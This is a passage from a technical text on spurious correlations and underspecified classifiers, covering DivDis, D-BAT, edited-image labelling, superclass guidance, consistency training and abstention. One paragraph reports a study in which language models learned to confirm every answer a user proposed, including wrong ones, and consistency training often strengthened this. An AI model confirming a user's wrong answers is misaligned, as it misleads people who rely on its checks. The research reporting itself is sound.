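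DivDis can also make results worse, as the row for wavy hair shows. Ordinary training already did fairly well on that task, presumably because the network relied on the right feature by default. These defaults vary widely between experiments. On Waterbirds without conflicting images, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 38.4 per cent from ordinary training, compared with 7.0 per cent here.

DivDis is also a questionable choice when conflicting images are available. On the original CelebA task, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent, while JTT, using group labels for tuning, reached 81.1 per cent. On chest X-rays, where many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it, DivDis raised the AUROC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. To get this small gain, Lee and colleagues had to choose unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing the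 cue.

A feature that is hard to learn may still go undiscovered. In one test, each image contained four small pictures that were perfectly correlated in training. A network with four heads reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on the handwritten digits but only 53.4 per cent on the photographs of objects, compared with 68.7 per cent for a network trained on the photograph task.

### Disagreement instead of independence

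Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. D-BAT trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. For two classes, the second network's loss on each unlabelled image includes

−α log(p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for the class in brackets. The expression in the logarithm is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each drew one at random, so the penalty is large when they agree.

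Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in the two-by-two case. Suppose the first network predicts from the grass, and the unlabelled images are cows on beaches and empty meadows in equal numbers. To disagree with the first network, the second must output 1 for the cow on a beach and 0 for the empty meadow, so it classifies by the cow.

The theorem assumes that the first network follows a single feature. Suppose it instead outputs 1 only when both features are present. It then outputs 0 for the two missing combinations, so the second network must output 1 for them, which means it outputs 1 whenever at least one feature is present. Neither network follows the cow rule, even though the unlabelled images are ideal.

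The table gives D-BAT's accuracy on images where the simple cue no longer predicts the label. In training, the cue and the object predicted the label equally well.

| Object and simple cue | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled images of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing, digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
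| Vehicle, digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The figure in the first row's last column comes from a version with five digits instead of ten, in which ordinary training scored 27.1 per cent. For vehicles, much of the benefit disappeared when the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better of the two networks by its accuracy on labelled validation images in which the cue was random, so their results rely on labels for conflicting images even though the training does not.

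They argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. Their version of an example from Lee and colleagues draws unlabelled points only from the missing combinations. The two correct candidates then give opposite answers on every unlabelled point, so each answer determines the other and the mutual information is at its maximum. But the original example draws unlabelled points from all four combinations, which makes the candidates independent, as in the table for cows and grass.

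Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, settled most of this disagreement by varying how often the cue was wrong in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when it was wrong in all of them, and DivDis when it was wrong in half. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. In their two-dimensional analysis, D-BAT's second classifier becomes the exact reverse of the first when the unlabelled data are balanced, so it misclassifies the training examples too. If the cue is right in every unlabelled image, neither method can do better than chance, because those images contain none of the combinations missing from the training data.

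A developer will seldom know how many of the unlabelled images are conflicting, so choosing between the methods in advance is hard. Training more heads does not avoid the problem, since Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement beyond two. Accuracy also depends on the network, and fell by up to 20 points when the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was used instead of the best. These figures are optimistic, because the experiments assumed somebody always chose the better candidate.

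*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) proposes keeping several candidate hypotheses while a model adapts to new images. On Waterbirds and coloured digits, using gradients to keep the hypotheses different worked best. The comparison reports average accuracy, which can hide failures on rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land.

### Asking for the missing labels

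A developer can create the missing combinations by editing photographs. They can replace the grass behind a cow with sand, remove the cow from another photograph of a meadow, and ask an annotator to label both edited images. In the two-by-two case, if there are no labelling errors, the two labels identify the rule.

| Label of the cow on a beach | Label of the empty meadow | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cow |
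| 0 | 1 | Grass |
| 0 | 0 | Both |
| 1 | 1 | At least one |

Each label halves the number of remaining rules, so it takes two labels to leave only one rule. The choice of images also matters, because a second cow on a beach gives the same information as the first, and another cow on grass eliminates no rules.

Because annotators make mistakes, it is worth having several label each image. If each annotator is wrong 1 time in 100 and each image gets one label, the labels for two images are both right about 98 per cent of the time. With three independent annotators for each image and a majority vote, that rises to about 99.94 per cent. More animals and settings require more labelled images. With three animals, each in its own setting, the developer needs labels for all six missing combinations unless they assume something about the rule.

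Two labels are enough to identify the rule, but a network may need many varied edited images to learn what cows look like away from grass. These images can be generated in bulk, with each label copied from the original photograph. Copying "cow" onto a picture whose background has been changed to sand assumes that the setting does not affect the label, which the data left undecided. That assumption is usually safe for cows, but it comes from prior knowledge, not from the experiment. Generators can supply the images whether labels are copied or newly collected, and *DDB* (2025) uses a diffusion model to balance a dataset.

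Chalupka and colleagues let the network choose the edits. Besides the simulated bars, they tested their procedure on handwritten digits with human annotators:

1. train a network on the labelled images;
2. find the smallest change to an image that should, according to the network, turn it into a chosen digit;
3. ask a person whether the changed image contains that digit;
4. add the answer to the training data and repeat.

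Early edits often failed to convince the annotators, which showed where the network was wrong. As the errors became rarer, the edits became larger, because changing one digit into another usually means adding or removing whole strokes. The same procedure could reveal that a network relies on grass to recognize cows, since the network might add a meadow to produce a cow and the annotator would report that there is no cow.

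Label queries work only if the label depends on the picture alone. An annotator can say whether an edited photograph shows a cow, but an edited X-ray has no biopsy result. When the label comes from a test such as a biopsy, the developer needs new patients whose images break the co-occurrence.

### Edits that become new cues

Editing can introduce another shortcut. If a developer leaves the original photographs untouched and adds edited ones only for the missing combinations, a network might learn to predict the label from the grass in original photographs and to reverse that prediction in edited ones.

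| Image | Correct label | "Grass, reversed if edited" |
|---|---|---|
| Original cow on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Original scene with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Cow edited onto a beach | 1 | 1 |
| Meadow with the cow edited out | 0 | 0 |
| Cow edited onto different grass | 1 | 0 |
| Scene with neither, edited onto a different beach | 0 | 1 |

The rule fits the first four rows perfectly without recognising a cow. It fails only on the last two rows, so the developer should also apply the same editing process to the usual combinations. Edits that look seamless to a person may still leave traces in sharpness, noise or compression. A classifier trained to separate edited images from originals can detect these traces. If it succeeds, real photographs of conflicting scenes are especially important for the final test.

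D-BAT has the same weakness. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the labelled and unlabelled collections are easy to tell apart, the second network can disagree with the first just by recognising which collection an image comes from. They needed much smaller values of α for large networks, which they attribute to how easily such networks find these shortcuts. Across their experiments, α ranged from 0.000001 to 1.

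They also tried generating the unlabelled examples automatically, by changing inputs slightly until the two classifiers disagreed. This worked for points in a plane but failed for images and deep networks, because tiny changes that mean nothing to a person can alter a network's answer.

### Masks and class names

Sometimes the developer knows which part of the picture the label describes and can use that knowledge in training. A segmentation mask marks the object's pixels. Painting out everything else during both training and use stops the classifier from relying on the grass, as long as the masks are accurate, including those for cows on beaches. An automatic segmentation program may fail on those images for the same reason as the classifier.

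Researchers can also use masks to choose between DivDis heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect a network's answer, to a training image of a digit above a vehicle. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Both heads labelled the image correctly, so the researchers chose between them using their knowledge that the label was supposed to name the vehicle.

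*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives the network a reason along with each training label. In experiments with spurious features added to the training data, networks trained this way had the highest accuracy on clean test images for every dataset and sample size tested. They also agreed with one another more often than ordinary networks did. Accuracy is better evidence than agreement, because networks that share a shortcut also agree.

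Writing a class name takes much less work than drawing a mask for every image. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. If the task changes from naming the bird to naming the background, the images and their numerical labels stay the same, so only the meaning of the labels can show which feature to use. A superclass, a broader category such as "bird" or "background", supplies that meaning.

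Their method, SupER, uses an autoencoder to compress each image into a list of features, which it divides into two parts. Given a phrase naming the superclass, such as "a bird", CLIP produces a map of the relevant regions. Training encourages the first part of the list to depend on those regions and the second part to depend on the rest of the image. Each part has its own classifier, which learns to predict the label, and the finished system keeps only the classifier for the first part.

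Using the word "bird" avoids some of CLIP's own bias towards backgrounds, because the word applies equally to every image in the collection and so cannot help separate waterbirds from landbirds. Liu and colleagues report that SupER did significantly better than strong baselines, especially when the test data contained combinations absent from training. The information missing from the training data comes partly from the developer, who supplied the word, and partly from CLIP's own training images, which show birds in many places.

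In their theoretical argument, they analyze a linear model in which features related to the superclass are strongly but not perfectly correlated with unrelated ones. They recommend discarding the unrelated features and spreading the weight across the related ones. Spreading the weight makes sense when nobody knows which related features are reliable, but it can preserve a shortcut on the object itself. If every cow in the training data wears an ear tag, the tag lies inside the region for "animal". A classifier that gives equal weight to the tag and the animal's shape would give no clear answer for a cow without a tag. A segmentation mask that includes the tag has the same limitation.

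### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers to related inputs, without needing correct labels for them. For photographs, the related inputs might be a picture and its mirror image. A classifier that relies on the cow passes this test, but so does one that relies on the grass, because both remain in the mirrored picture. The training can distinguish between these classifiers only if the related pictures show the same cow in different settings. The developer then assumes that the setting is irrelevant to the label, just as when copying labels onto edited images.

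*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven consistency training methods on language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the methods had the model generate new labels, for example by keeping its most confident answer or asking it to revise a draft, and then trained the model on them. One set of models had learned the "ambiance" shortcut from restaurant reviews without counter-examples. The effect on this shortcut was close to neutral, so consistency training did not reliably correct it or, on the whole, entrench it.

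Another experiment in the same paper did find entrenchment, and its training data had a similar gap. The models learned from arithmetic conversations in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. "Confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer" fit these conversations equally well. In tests with wrong answers, consistency training reduced the tendency to confirm them in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method, and each of the seven methods increased it more often than it reduced it.

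The paper's theory explains part of the difference. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and suppresses the fault if they are less likely to have it. This selection would amplify the fault in a classifier that confidently calls a cow on a beach "not cow". However, the experiments suggest that selection was often a minor factor, and that much of the change came from training on text the model had written.

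*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that when an image classifier trains on the labels it predicts for unlabelled images, a spurious correlation can make those labels wrong, and the errors then spread through training. Methods that instead make the features of labelled and unlabelled images similar may match backgrounds rather than objects. On the paper's benchmarks, some of these methods did worse than ordinary training.

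### When to abstain

If nobody can supply conflicting images, labels for edited images or a reliable description of what the label means, the classifier should abstain on the combinations missing from its training data. Pairs of candidate classifiers, such as those produced by DivDis and D-BAT, can help to recognise these combinations. A rule that looks for a cow and a rule that looks for grass disagree on exactly two combinations, the cow on a beach and the empty meadow. A rule that requires both features and a rule that requires at least one disagree on the same two. Disagreement can therefore identify the right images for abstention even when neither candidate follows the correct rule.

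Pagliardini and colleagues average the candidates' probabilities, so if one gives 0.95 for "cow" and the other 0.05, the result is an uninformative 0.5. To test the effect, they trained networks on five classes of small photographs, then showed them photographs from other classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave answers with probabilities above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was about the same, at 92 and 91.2 per cent.

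The heads have to disagree about the right kind of change. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clear satellite and aerial images and to disagree on blurred copies, which needs no extra photographs. But a blurred photograph of a cow on grass still has a grass background, so heads trained only this way might still agree on the wrong answer for a cow on a beach. Spurious correlations in the training data can also undermine detectors of unfamiliar images, according to *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A detector that has learned to associate grass with cows may treat an empty meadow as familiar.

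Whether to abstain also depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with human review. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the image to a person has a loss of c, abstaining has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of an error is above c. In the earlier Bayesian example, the probability that a cow on a beach should have the label "cow" stopped at about 0.92, so the classifier should answer "cow" only if c is above about 0.08. It probably is for a photo album, but probably not for a medical diagnosis.

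The alternative is to use the classifier only where the missing combinations will not occur. Restricting it to familiar settings is not enough, because a camera overlooking a pasture will photograph an empty meadow when the cows leave, and the cow collection has no labelled example of one. Using the classifier to sort the rest of the archive that the training photographs came from is much safer, provided the training set was a random sample of that archive.

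Someone should check a random sample of the images the classifier receives to see whether the limit holds. If 300 independent images include no conflicting ones, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of conflicting images is about 1 per cent. They should repeat the check whenever the season, the cameras or the users change, because any of these changes can introduce combinations absent from the training data.
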